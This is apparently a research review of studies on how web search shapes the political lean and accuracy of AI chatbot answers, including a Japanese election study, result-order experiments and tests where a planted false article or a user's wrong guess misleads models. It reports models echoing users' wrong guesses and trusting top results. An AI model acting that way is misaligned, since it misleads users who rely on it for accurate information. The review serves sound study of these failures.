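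The average leaning of the cited sources also depends on which questions an audit asks. Suppose a system's sources average −0.1 on sport and −0.4 on abortion, with the same number of citations per answer. A set of 90 questions on sport and ten on abortion gives an average of −0.13, while an equal mix gives −0.25. Two audits could therefore report different leanings for the same system even if it treats each topic the same way in both. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 27% of the queries were about arts and entertainment and 17% were about sport.

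Citation audits also miss the pages a chatbot retrieves but doesn't cite, which were the majority in the donated histories. If a model read ten pages against nuclear power and cited one neutral government report, the audit would count only the report. Answers with no citations give an audit nothing to rate, even though they may take a clear position.

Readers do not seem to reward or punish any of this. Yang took 1,534 comparisons in which both answers cited news and the user picked a winner, and tested which features predicted the choice. The test used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a quality score q and assumes that

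P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(q_A − q_B))

The score q is a weighted sum of features such as the answer's length, its number of citations, and the shares of left-leaning and high-reliability outlets among its news sources. Users preferred longer answers, but neither the political leaning nor the reliability of the cited news had a statistically significant association with their choice.

The test may have found no link between users' ratings and the outlets a model cites because people rarely look closely at the sources. Or liberals and conservatives may prefer different outlets and cancel each other out, which the test could not detect because it did not account for users' politics. Right-leaning outlets were also too rare in the data to show much about how people react to them. Still, if users' ratings don't depend on which outlets a model cites, a company that tunes its models to those ratings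 has little reason to correct a political lean in the sources.

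## An election study that changed the search tool and switched it off

Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, tested how search affects models' answers around Japan's Lower House election of 8 February 2026. They gave one model two different search tools during the campaign, and after the election they tested several models with search switched off. Changing the search while keeping the question the same can show whether other sources, or none, would have produced a different answer. Citation audits can't show this because they only record the sources that accompany an answer.

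### One political view, eleven parties

Japanese voters fill part of the Lower House by choosing a party instead of a candidate, and eleven parties competed for those seats. Miyazaki and Hall asked AI models which party an invented voter should support. Each voter profile included one of two genders, one of 11 regions, and an urban or rural home. Most profiles also included the voter's most important issue, chosen from 12, and a left-leaning or right-leaning view on it. Control profiles included no view. The 24 possible views and the control make 25 conditions, for a total of 2 × 2 × 11 × 25 = 1,100 profiles.

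Every day for seven days, the researchers sent the full set of profiles to five model settings: OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast in two versions, one that searched the web and one that searched both the web and X. Technical errors prevented two days of GPT-4o Mini runs, so the total was 36,300 profiles, counting each day's repeats. The researchers prompted the models in Japanese to search for the latest news and write the name of one party on the first line.

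The effect of a view is the share of answers that name a party when the profile states that view, minus the share when the profile states none:

effect = P(party | view) − P(party | no view)

When prompts included no stated view, the models rarely suggested the Japanese Communist Party. They named it in 0% to 1.6% of answers in four settings, and GPT-5 Mini named it in 7.3%. GPT-4o Mini and both versions of Grok named the conservative Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) in 41% to 50% of answers, while GPT-5 Mini and Gemini refused more than half of these requests.

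Miyazaki and Hall report that adding a single policy view shifted recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while demographic details shifted them by 0.5 to 7.0 points. For example, opposing a change to Japan's pacifist constitution raised recommendations for the Communist Party by 37 to 98 points, depending on the model. The table gives the effect on Communist recommendations in percentage points. Its first column shows the average effect of the 12 left-leaning views in the study's regression tables.

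| Model setting | Average left-leaning view | Against nuclear power | For ending the consumption tax on food |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 28.8 | 74.6 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 53.0 | 27.5 | −7.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.5 | 32.1 | 5.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, web only | 59.8 | 90.5 | −1.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, web and X | 59.3 | 66.9 | 0.0 |

The headline range of 50 to 98 points therefore applies only to the views with strong effects. A wish to end the tax on food, for example, hardly moved any model towards the Communists.

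Accurate policy matching doesn't explain why the models settled on the Communist Party. According to a newspaper's questionnaire and a summary of the parties' manifestos, the party was never alone in holding a left-leaning position. The small Social Democratic Party usually agreed with it, and the left-wing party Reiwa often did. The Social Democrats supported closer relations with China, while the Communists answered "neither". Yet when a profile favoured cooperation with China, Communist recommendations rose by 60 points in GPT-5 Mini and 42 in Gemini.

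However, the design could exaggerate a small preference. When a profile states only one view, several parties may fit it equally well, but the model still has to name one. If a model is slightly more familiar with the Communist Party, founded in 1922, than with Reiwa, founded in 2019, it could break nearly every tie in the Communist Party's favor. A slight preference could then produce a 90% share.

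Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, gave a model more to work with. They took 6,022 Germans who had voted in the 2025 federal election and told Gemini 3 Flash each person's positions on taxes, immigration and climate, along with how much each issue mattered to them. To find the party that fitted best, they scored every party by

congruence = −Σ w · |x − z|, summed over the three issues

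Here x is the voter's position on a scale from 1 to 11, z is the party's position according to experts, and w is the importance of the issue, from 1 to 5. If a voter at 9 on immigration gives the issue an importance of 5, a party at 10 scores −5 on that issue and a party at 6 scores −15. Gemini named the best-fitting party for just under 70% of voters. It recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of voters, although the AfD was the best fit for about 19%. It recommended the left-wing Die Linke to 2%, although Die Linke was the best fit for 5%. When Gemini chose the wrong party, that party was usually in the correct left or right bloc. Models can favour one party over similar ones even when they have enough information to tell them apart, and the favoured party can be on the right. Atkinson and Saproza did not compare answers with and without search, so their results do not show where the preference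 comes from.

### Adding X to the search

The two versions of Grok used the same underlying model. Adding X reduced the LDP's share of recommendations by 1.4 points and the Communist Party's by 1.0. Reiwa gained 1.9 points and the Social Democrats 0.6. Together, the three left-wing parties, including the Communists, gained a net 1.5 points. Miyazaki and Hall call this a modest shift to the left, and note that it contradicts the American expectation that content on X pulls answers to the right.

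Changes on individual issues were much larger than these averages, which are small because increases on some issues nearly cancelled out decreases on others. Among profiles opposed to nuclear power, the share that Grok directed to the Communist Party fell from 92% to 67% when it also searched X. Among those who wanted married couples to be able to keep separate surnames, the share rose from 30% to 46%. Each percentage is based on about 300 answers, so chance is unlikely to explain these changes.

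One version of Grok was told to "Search the web" and the other to "Search the web and X", so the prompt changed along with the search tool. Miyazaki and Hall write that the comparison isolates the effect of content from X, but naming X in the prompt may also have changed how many searches Grok ran, what it searched for or how much weight it gave to posts. This possibility is worth taking seriously because, in July 2025, changing "you" to "one" in a question led Grok 4 to run different searches. Giving both versions the same neutral instruction, such as "search for current information", would have avoided the problem. The researchers also did not measure the stance of the posts that Grok found.

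*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) has a similar problem. To study how 705 Americans responded to visibly partisan fact-checkers, the researchers built two chatbots on GPT-5.1. They restricted one to left-leaning outlets and the other to right-leaning ones, and instructed each to adopt the matching ideology. That suited their purpose, but if the two chatbots framed a story differently, the outlets, the instructions or both could be responsible.

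### An open party website and closed newspapers

Miyazaki and Hall trace the Communist recommendations to what the models could read. They say the Communist Party runs a free website that includes its daily newspaper, *Shimbun Akahata*, while major Japanese newspapers block the crawlers that AI companies use to collect web pages. They add that models often classify *Akahata* as news media, so they may treat party messaging as independent reporting. *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor*, a summary from the Stanford research centre APARC, gives this as the reason for the result.

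Some of the evidence fits this explanation. The Communist Party's website was among the most-cited sources in every setting that regularly gave links. Party websites, mainly the Communists', were the main source in 42.2% of GPT-5 Mini's answers, compared with 12.9% for national newspapers.

The evidence on classification is weaker. The researchers asked four models to label 30 web addresses as either news media or public relations, 100 times each with search on and 100 times with it off. The models labelled newspapers and broadcasters correctly almost every time but called some party pages news, and searching did not reliably help. Miyazaki and Hall acknowledge that "news" is not clearly the wrong label for *Akahata*, which publishes news articles and signed editorials under a newspaper masthead. The test also doesn't show whether the labels affected the voting advice, since a model could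 label *Akahata* as news and still correctly identify the party that owns it.

The claim about blocking is also uncertain. Newspapers use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages they may visit, but a crawler can ignore it. In their abstract, Miyazaki and Hall write that major outlets block AI crawlers, but in their discussion they say only that broad enforcement would cut off access. They cite the Japan Newspaper Publishers & Editors Association's *Statement on Protecting News Content in Generative AI* (2025), which says that members' articles appear as references in AI answers despite their robots.txt files. The newspapers Asahi and Nikkei make a similar allegation in court against an AI search company, according to Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026).

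Asia News Network's *Japanese newspaper group demands government build system for blocking AI searches* (2026) reports, however, that the publishers say they cannot keep their articles out of Google's AI search without also leaving its ordinary search. If this also applies to the search tool behind Gemini 2.5 Flash, newspapers blocking AI search can't explain why that model moved so strongly towards the Communists.

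Grok provides the clearest evidence against the explanation. National newspapers were the main source in 48.0% of its answers with web search alone and 41.2% with X added, and Nikkei was the most-cited site in the web-only version. If a lack of newspapers pushed models towards the Communist Party, Grok should have moved less than GPT-5 Mini, but on average it moved more. This comparison does not rule out the explanation, because the models differ in other ways and a link to Nikkei doesn't prove that Grok read the full article. A direct test would be to block the party's website in the search tool and send the same profiles again.

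Such a test would need to allow for pages that search systems have already stored. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) measured how search agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google collect pages. After a page changed, answers could reflect the old version for about 30 minutes to more than a day. A page that had failed to load could also stay out of answers after its owner fixed it. A site's current robots.txt file therefore does not always show what a model can read on a given day.

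### With search switched off

On 11 March 2026, Miyazaki and Hall sent the 1,100 profiles to GPT-4o Mini, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the web-only version of Grok, once with search and once without. Left-leaning views still increased recommendations for the Communist Party in all four models. Without search, the effect was about the same or slightly larger in GPT-4o Mini and Grok, but much weaker in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini.

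The study mainly compares answers with search before the election to answers without search a month after it, so the date changed as well. The date seems to have mattered for GPT-5 Mini. With search on in March, stating a right-leaning view reduced its Communist recommendations by 25 percentage points, so the party's share in the control condition must have been at least 25%, compared with 7.3% during the campaign. The March answers with search are therefore the better baseline for measuring the effect of search.

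On 17 March the researchers repeated the test on four models then at the frontier, using 100 profiles for each model with search and 100 without. The table shows how much left-leaning views raised Communist recommendations, in percentage points.

| Model | With search | Without search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56 | 60 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 | 42 |

The fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused 96 of the 100 requests without search, which left too few recommendations to compare. Search made almost no difference for the other three. Each condition contained 48 left-leaning profiles, so a gap of four to six points represents only two or three answers. The test could have missed a moderate effect of search, but it shows that left-leaning views can have a large effect without search. The Grok 4.20 results call for caution because xAI released the model in February 2026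 and may have trained it on material about the election.

Search appeared to reverse the effect of right-leaning views on how often Grok 4.20 recommended the LDP. These views reduced the LDP's share by 33 points with search on and increased it by 29 with search off. However, both figures are comparisons with a control condition of only four profiles. Other results in the appendix imply that at least three of the four control answers named the LDP with search, and only one or two did without it. If the numbers were three and one, the LDP's share among right-leaning profiles was 42% with search and 54% without. This difference is much smaller than the reversal suggests, and a few control answers may have produced most of it.

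These tests suggest that search changes the size of the effect in some models, while the tendency to recommend the Communists to left-leaning voters may come from training. The training data for GPT-4o Mini, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash ended between October 2023 and January 2025. Without search, these models had no information from the campaign and could have had little about the Centrist Reform Coalition, which two existing parties formed shortly before the election. Missing information about new parties could push a model's recommendations towards old ones.

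The open website could still matter, because developers may have collected its pages for training. A model without search can't look up the latest *Akahata*, but its weights may reflect years of earlier issues. Miyazaki and Hall's explanation would then be partly right about the cause but wrong that it takes effect during search. Nobody has tested this for the Japanese parties.

### Which sites refuse AI crawlers

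There is stronger evidence that reliable news sites refuse AI crawlers more often than unreliable ones. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) examined robots.txt files from more than 3,000 reputable news sites and nearly 500 sites known for misinformation. Of the reputable sites, 60.0% refused at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The share among reputable sites had been 23% in September 2023.

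Many of these rules target crawlers that gather training data, while separate crawlers fetch pages when users ask questions. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that only 6.5% of websites of all kinds refused the crawler ChatGPT uses to answer users' requests, but 40% to 50% of the reputable news sites in Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues' sample refused it. The Wall Street Journal, Le Monde and several other newspapers with licensing agreements admitted OpenAI's crawlers and refused those of its rivals. Models from different companies could therefore send the same query and have different newspapers available.

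Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues compared sites by reliability and did not test any model's answers. Their results make it plausible that blocking changes what models learn and retrieve, but do not show that blocking favours a particular party.

Which remedy would help depends on what causes a model's recommendations. In *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, an article in the Free Systems newsletter, Hall recommends licensing deals that would let models read newspapers. He also recommends providing nonpartisan data on party positions in a form that models can easily use. Access to newspapers might help GPT-5 Mini, whose recommendations depended heavily on search. It seems less likely to change GPT-5.4, which favoured the Communists about as strongly with search off. Data on party positions could help both models if they look it up and use it. Hall discloses consulting income from Meta, which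 competes with the companies in the study.

### Other tests with and without search

Few studies switch search on and off and measure the stance of the answers. Damião and colleagues compared different products, Copilot with search and ChatGPT without it, and the test on 1,000 real ChatGPT messages did not score stance. Miyazaki and Hall's appendix is therefore unusually direct evidence, although it covers only party recommendations in one country, not positions on the issues themselves.

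More is known about how search affects accuracy. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models on claims that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had already rated. The models had to choose among six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The researchers scored each label by

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

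where P is the share of the model's uses of that label that were correct, and R is the share of claims with that label that the model identified. They then averaged the six scores, so that 1 means perfect agreement with PolitiFact. Standard models without search scored only about 0.1 to 0.3.

Web search raised the score by 0.50 for GPT-4o and 0.35 for GPT-4o mini, while Gemini's search versions scored lower than its standard ones. Part of OpenAI's gain may come from other differences between the models, because the researchers compared its ordinary models with separate search models instead of switching search on and off in the same model. The researchers suggest that Gemini struggled to find useful evidence, since it almost never gave links. But missing links are weak evidence of failed searches. In the Japanese study, Gemini 2.5 Flash included links in only 0.1% of its answers, and Miyazaki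 and Hall concluded that it was retrieving content without showing the links.

DeVerna and colleagues also gave the models summaries from a curated collection of PolitiFact articles. This improved scores by 233% on average, and GPT-4o reached 0.90. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and for 98% of claims the six summaries supplied included the right one, so a model could score well by finding the matching claim and copying its label. The experiment shows how much a model's answer can depend on receiving the right document, but it barely tests how well the model weighs conflicting evidence. Weighing evidence is the harder task on a question such as nuclear power, where no page has an agreed verdict to copy.

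## Experiments that vary result order, query wording and starting beliefs

Switching search on and off shows whether searching affects an answer, but not which part of the search is responsible. To separate the parts, an experimenter needs a search tool that always gives the same results for the same query, and a document collection small enough to label in full. The live web offers neither, so Xiao and Yu (2026) built 1,000 small fictional collections and had ten models search them.

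Each collection contains 19 to 29 documents, typically 17 or 18 words long. A program generated them by filling templates with invented names and dates, so no model could have learned the answers in training. One question is who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Three documents support the right answer, Ines Ashdown, two support a wrong one, Maren Morrow, and the other 15 are irrelevant. The model can use a keyword search, which returns up to three titles with short extracts, and a reader, which opens one document in full. The software logs every query, result, opened document and answer.

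### Swapping two search results

In the order test, the model's first search always returned the same three documents: one supporting the wrong answer, one supporting the right answer and one neutral. Each model faced 200 collections twice, once with the wrong document above the right one and once below it. The order effect is

effect = P(wrong answer | wrong document first) − P(wrong answer | right document first)

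The table shows this effect in percentage points. It also shows the effect when the model had no search tool and instead received all the relevant documents in full. A further figure shows how often the searching model declined to choose an answer.

| Model | Effect when searching | Effect with all evidence supplied | Declined to choose when searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.5 | 21% |
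| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 0.0 | 8% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 7.5 | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | −1.0 | 41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 0.0 | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 0.5 | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 0.0 | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 14% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 27% |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 89% |

Xiao and Yu detected an order effect during search in every model except Fable 5. Fable 5 returned 74 empty responses in 400 trials, so its effect could be anywhere from −8.5 to +28.5 points, depending on what the missing answers would have been.

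GLM-5 has the smallest effect mainly because it rarely chose an answer. With the wrong document first, it chose one in only 8.6% of trials, and an effect of 7.6 points means that nearly all of those answers were wrong. Order may therefore matter a good deal in the few trials where a cautious model answers.

The logs show that the two models failed for different reasons when the wrong document came first. Opus 5 opened the right document in only 58 of 200 trials. It never gave the wrong answer in those 58, but it did in 43% of the rest, so its errors came from not opening the right document. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the right document in 193 trials and still gave the wrong answer in 69% of them.

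Declining to choose a side was a reasonable response in this test, but trusting the first result was not. The model could make only three tool calls, so after one search it could open just two documents, which might directly contradict each other. Their wording offered little help. When the researchers showed Haiku 4.5 pairs of texts from opposite sides, it sorted them correctly 59% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The test therefore mostly measures what a model does when the evidence is evenly balanced.

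The size of the effect also depends on the set-up. For Opus 5, it was 7.0 points under one earlier version of the rules for tool calls and results pages, and 36.0 points under another. The effect was positive for every model in every version, so its direction is more reliable than its size.

### Does searching make order matter more?

When Xiao and Yu gave the models all the evidence in full, they detected an order effect only in Qwen3-Next. They ruled out an effect of more than five points in the other nine models. This suggests that models are more sensitive to order when they search, but the two conditions also differ in other ways.

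When all the documents were supplied, the model had three for the right answer and two for the wrong one, so it could follow the majority. A model that had to search saw one document for each answer on its first page of results. It also saw short extracts instead of full texts, and had to make more tool calls to read further. The researchers also shuffled the remaining documents separately for each version of the supplied evidence, so the versions differed in more than which document came first. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap.

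Other experiments did find order effects in supplied evidence. *When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) gave six small open models 920 yes-or-no health questions, each with one web page supporting the correct answer and one contradicting it. Average accuracy was 82.5% when the correct page came first and 71.4% when it came second. Reversing the pages changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of answers, depending on the model. These models had to answer yes or no, whereas Xiao and Yu's could decline to answer.

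In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), models decided legal disputes after reading arguments from both parties. The winner depended on the order of the arguments in 11% to 58% of trials, and some models favoured the second party instead of the first. Order can therefore affect a model's decision even when the model does not search. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that order generally affected reasoning models less than other models.

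An item's rank in a list sometimes has little effect on whether a model chooses it. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports that when the order of a list was random, most models showed only a weak preference for particular positions, weaker than the preference people showed.

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built artificial webs with 15,476 articles in total and put one plausible false article at the top of the model's first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, although the true articles were still available and it had up to 100 rounds of tool calls. It averaged 6.61 calls, barely more than the 6.45 it made without the false article. A small group of people using the same search tool scored 93% with the false article and 98% without it.

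However, the comparison condition did not contain the false article, so the drop combines the effect of the article's claims with the effect of its position. Shah and Ozgur hypothesize that models rely too much on the top result. Testing this would require putting the same article in tenth place.

### A wrong guess from the user

In Xiao and Yu's second test, the user suggested a wrong answer before the model began searching. For example, the user might ask who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables and add, "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure — can you check?" Three documents supported Corvane and three supported the right author. The documents for the right author were first-hand records from the time, so a careful reader had grounds to prefer them. The model could make up to eight tool calls.

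Counter-evidence here means documents that support the right answer against the user's guess. The first three columns show how many percentage points each measure fell compared with the same question asked without a guess. The last column covers only trials in which the model opened counter-evidence after the user gave a guess.

| Model | Accuracy | Retrieved counter-evidence | Opened counter-evidence | Still gave the user's wrong answer |
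|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 25% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 18% |

Luna's searches went wrong because of the queries it wrote. The share of its queries that named the wrong candidate rose from 14% without a guess to 79% with one, and the keyword search returned documents about that person. As a result, the share of trials in which Luna retrieved counter-evidence fell from 76.0% to 20.5%. Its sister model Sol followed the same pattern.

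Qwen3-Next usually found the counter-evidence but did not open it. Haiku 4.5 found and opened it as often as before, but was then more likely to agree with the user. It gave the wrong answer in 18% of these trials, up from 5% without a guess. Opus 5, Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 showed no detectable loss of accuracy. Xiao and Yu excluded Fable 5 because too many of its answers were missing.

Luna's result is partly due to the search tool. Keyword search ranks documents higher when they repeat a name from the query, and the documents for the two candidates were deliberately written with different vocabulary. A search engine that matches meaning might return both sides even for a slanted query. The experiments with people on narrow queries give some reason to expect the problem on the real web, but not necessarily on this scale.

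The test also can't show why a model goes along with the user. The model may be looking for confirmation, relying on the user's knowledge or trying to please. Relying on the user can help, since a correct guess from the user improved accuracy for most models, by as much as 30.5 points for Luna.

The wording of a user's question can affect whether a model answers correctly, even when the evidence is good. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) tested models on health questions whose wording agreed with the correct answer, contradicted it, or was neutral. Across all models and datasets, answers were most often correct when the wording agreed with the correct answer and least often when it contradicted it. Contradictory wording often outweighed helpful documents. Haiku 4.5's errors seem to be cases where this happened.

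### Telling a model to look for the other side

The same remedy may not suit all models if they fail at different stages. Xiao and Yu tried two instructions on six models that had received a wrong guess. The first was to search for evidence against the model's leading hypothesis, and the second was to open at least one source for each candidate answer the model had seen.

Telling the models to search for opposing evidence raised Sol's accuracy by 40.0 points, nearly all of what it had lost because of the wrong guess, and Luna's by 30.0. Both models also retrieved much more counter-evidence. Telling them to read both sides helped only about half as much, perhaps because a model can't read a second side when its results mention only one candidate. Qwen3-Next gained 23.0 points from the first instruction and only 1.5 from the second.

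GLM-5 gained 30.1 points from the first instruction while hardly changing what it opened. It was already reading the counter-evidence, so the instruction probably changed how it weighed what it read. MiniMax M2.5 opened more counter-evidence but became 10.5 points less accurate. How often a model reads opposing pages is therefore a poor measure of whether its answers are improving. The researchers call these tests exploratory and did not run them on Haiku 4.5.

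A third experiment tested the effect of earlier searches. The researchers filled each model's history with ten steps that followed a false lead, or with ten irrelevant steps of about the same length, and recorded whether the model ever switched to the line of search that led to the answer. Qwen3-Next switched in 87% of trials after the irrelevant steps and in 23.5% after the false lead. The false lead reduced switching by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points in seven other models, and MiniMax M2.5 always switched.

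This supports part of the loop that Xiao, Wang and colleagues described, in which early findings shape later queries. But the effect was modest in most of the models, and the researchers had written the history themselves. When they let models build their own history of following a false lead, many stopped searching before they had a fair chance to abandon it.

### Queries that reveal the asker's politics

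A user's query can reveal a political leaning without stating a guess. In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) tested whether such signals affect retrievers, the programs that match queries to documents. They used about 17,000 news articles, with equal numbers from the left and the right. For each of 1,000 news stories, GPT-5-mini wrote pairs of queries on the same aspect of the story, one worded as a left-leaning reader might word it and the other as a right-leaning reader might. For example, one query on a proposed minimum wage was about how it would benefit low-income workers, and the other was about the job losses it would cause.

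The lean of a results page is

lean = (R − L) / k

where R and L are the numbers of right-leaning and left-leaning articles among the first k results, here ten. The researchers subtracted the lean for the left-leaning query from the lean for the right-leaning one. The result can range from −2 to +2, and a positive number means that each query tended to bring up its own side.

The average gap was positive but small for all six retrievers, between 0.023 and 0.045. Replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one changes the lean of a ten-result page by 0.2, so the average gap is equal to one such replacement in every four to nine pairs of queries. Even if a model's answers closely followed the lean of its sources, a gap of this size would barely change them.

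Part of the gap may come from good retrieval. A query about job losses should return articles about job losses, and right-leaning outlets may publish more of those. Tang and colleagues found that differences in vocabulary explained little of the gap, but adjusting for vocabulary can't remove a difference in what the two people are asking. The labels also describe political leaning, so they don't show which articles supported the minimum wage.

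The gaps among relevant articles were larger, from 0.069 to 0.195, for real questions from two political forums on Reddit. These questions were not matched by topic, so liberals and conservatives may have been asking about different things. After the researchers adjusted for vocabulary, the gap was no longer statistically significant for two of the retrievers that had shown one.

No language model wrote an answer in these tests, and each retriever received the user's words unchanged. A model that rewrites the question might remove the political signal, but results on dialect in the same paper suggest this may not work. The matching doctor's answer ranked lower for health questions written in African American Language than for questions in mainstream English, even after the former were translated into mainstream English.

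### What rewriting a query does to the retriever

*Masking or Mitigating?* tests query rewriting directly. Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) use "bias" to mean a retriever's preference for superficial features, not a political slant. They tested preferences for short documents, documents that repeat the query's exact words, documents that mention a name many times, and documents that put the key fact near the beginning. These preferences could still affect search results on a contested question. For example, a short campaign page that repeats "nuclear power" in every line might outrank a long official review that discusses the costs on page 40.

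The researchers gave six retrievers pairs of documents that contained the same fact but differed in one of these features. For each pair they calculated δ, the retriever's score for the document with the favoured feature minus its score for the other. They summarised 200 pairs with a t-statistic:

t = mean(δ) / (sd(δ) / √n)

Here sd(δ) is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of pairs. When a language model rewrote the query, the average size of t fell from 8.72 to 4.02, which gives the paper's headline figure of a 54% reduction in bias.

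But t can fall without the preference getting weaker. If the mean difference is 0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.20, t is 7.1 for 200 pairs. If rewriting adds enough noise to the scores to double the standard deviation, t drops to 3.5 even though the mean difference is the same. Goyal and colleagues found signs of such noise. After rewriting, the retrievers' scores depended more strongly on where the fact appeared and on how often the document repeated the query's words.

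A harder test paired a document that had all the favoured features but lacked the answer with one that contained the answer amid unrelated text. One retriever ranked the document with the answer higher in only 2.0% of cases with the original query and 3.6% with a rewritten one. The figure rose to 20.0% when a language model first wrote a passage that might answer the question and the retriever searched for documents resembling it.

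On a factual question, the invented passage probably helps because it resembles the kind of document the user needs. On a contested question, such as whether to build more reactors, a model would have to invent an argument, and the search might then favour documents that agree with that argument. Goyal and colleagues did not test contested questions or final answers, so this risk is only a possibility.

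### Fifteen questions in one conversation

Ratnakar and Raghavendra (2025), in *The Chameleon Nature of LLMs*, measured the stances that models took on contested topics while searching the web. They asked Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash 15 consecutive questions on each of 1,180 topics, such as vaccines and renewable energy. For each question, the model wrote a web query and received the top 20 pages from Google. GPT-4o labelled each answer supportive, critical, balanced or unclear.

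A conversation with 15 answers can have at most 14 label changes. GPT-4o mini averaged about 9.2 changes, Llama 4 Maverick 5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 1.9. The paper calls this a "reliability crisis", but its design does not support a conclusion that strong.

Answers can differ because of what the questions call for. Between 30% and 40% of the questions are requests for counter-evidence, a critique of the methods, an answer to a hypothetical or a discussion of trade-offs. For example, a model that supports nuclear power and lists its drawbacks when asked has not changed its stance.

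The labels are a more serious problem, because they could penalise a steady model and reward one that flatters the user. GPT-4o was instructed to label an answer supportive if it agreed with the premise and critical if it disputed it. If a user first suggests that reactors are safe and then that they are dangerous, a model that answers "safe" both times would get one supportive label and one critical label, which counts as a change. A model that agrees with the user both times would get two supportive labels, which counts as consistency.

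Ratnakar and Raghavendra argue that relying on the same sources makes models defer to the wording of a question. Their evidence is a correlation of 0.43 between how often a model reused sources and how often its label changed. They tested only three models, so the correlation could reflect other differences between them, and they did not vary the sources to test whether reuse causes the label changes.

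The study also had no condition without search, so it can't show that searching caused any of the changes. Conversation alone might have caused them. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which persuasion over several turns changed models' stances. A better test would run the same conversations with and without search, and label each answer's position on one fixed statement, such as "The country should build more nuclear power stations".

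### From known answers to contested questions

Xiao and Yu's experiment is the strongest of these because it changed one condition at a time and recorded each step of the search. But every question in it has a right answer, such as who directed a symposium. Whether to build reactors has no right answer in the same sense, so applying the results to stance requires an inference.

The inference is most convincing for queries, because Luna copied the user's guess into its searches, and that habit doesn't depend on whether the guess was true. If a user writes, "I think nuclear power is too expensive, can you check?", a model with the same habit would search for pages about high costs.

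There is also some direct evidence that models give more weight to the passages they see first. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) reports this effect on a set of 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable, with an average of nine passages per question. However, the models did not search for the passages themselves, and some questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, are more about evidence than values.

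The effects could be weaker on contested questions for several reasons. The models had no prior information about the Stellenbrook Symposium, but they were trained on a lot of text about nuclear power and may already lean one way. That lean could weaken the effect of the first search result, or strengthen it when the two agree. Real pages also name their publisher and often discuss the opposing case, so a model that opens only one page may still encounter both sides. Finally, models can give neutral answers, and those that often declined to choose in the order test might mostly do this, which would leave their stance scores almost unchanged.

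The number of searches probably also matters. Three tool calls is plausible for a quick chatbot answer, since ChatGPT 5.5 Instant averaged fewer than two queries in the logs that Jiang and colleagues collected. The 5.4 Thinking setting averaged nearly twelve, which gives a model many more chances to move past the first results. None of these experiments swapped a page supporting nuclear power for one opposing it during a live search and then scored the stance of the answer, which would test whether the model uses those chances.

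## Experiments with fixed documents and changed source names

Researchers can avoid the complications of a live search by giving the model its documents directly. If the model receives pages from both sides of a question, any lean in its answer must come from how it reads and selects from them, including any preferences already in its weights. Queries, rankings and unopened pages can't be the cause. Researchers can then change a single sentence, or the name of a newspaper, and see whether the answer changes.

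### What made a paragraph convincing in 2024

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) reports an early test of this kind on contested questions such as "Can nuclear power solve climate change?" The researchers had one model write the questions and another turn each into two opposite statements. They searched Google for both statements, kept the most relevant passage from each page, and had two other models label whether it supported yes or no. They tested five models, and the set for Llama 2 has 238 questions and 2,208 paragraphs.

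The model read one "yes" paragraph and one "no" paragraph, without a web address, and had to answer yes or no using only those texts. The researchers measured how convincing a paragraph was by its win rate:

win rate = comparisons in which the answer agrees with the paragraph / all its comparisons

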